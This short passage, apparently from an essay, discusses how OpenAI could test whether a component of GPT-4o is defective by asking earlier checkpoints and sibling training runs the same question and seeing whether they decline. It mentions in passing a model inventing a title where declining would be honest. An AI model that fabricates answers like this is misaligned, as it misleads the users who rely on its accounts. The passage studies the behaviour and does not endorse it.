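Only OpenAI could easily find out whether a part of GPT-4o was defective, because it hasn't released the model's weights. It could ask earlier checkpoints, and models from other runs of the same training, the same question. If those versions declined to answer, and training hadn't rewarded inventing a title more than declining, that would be good evidence of a malfunction.
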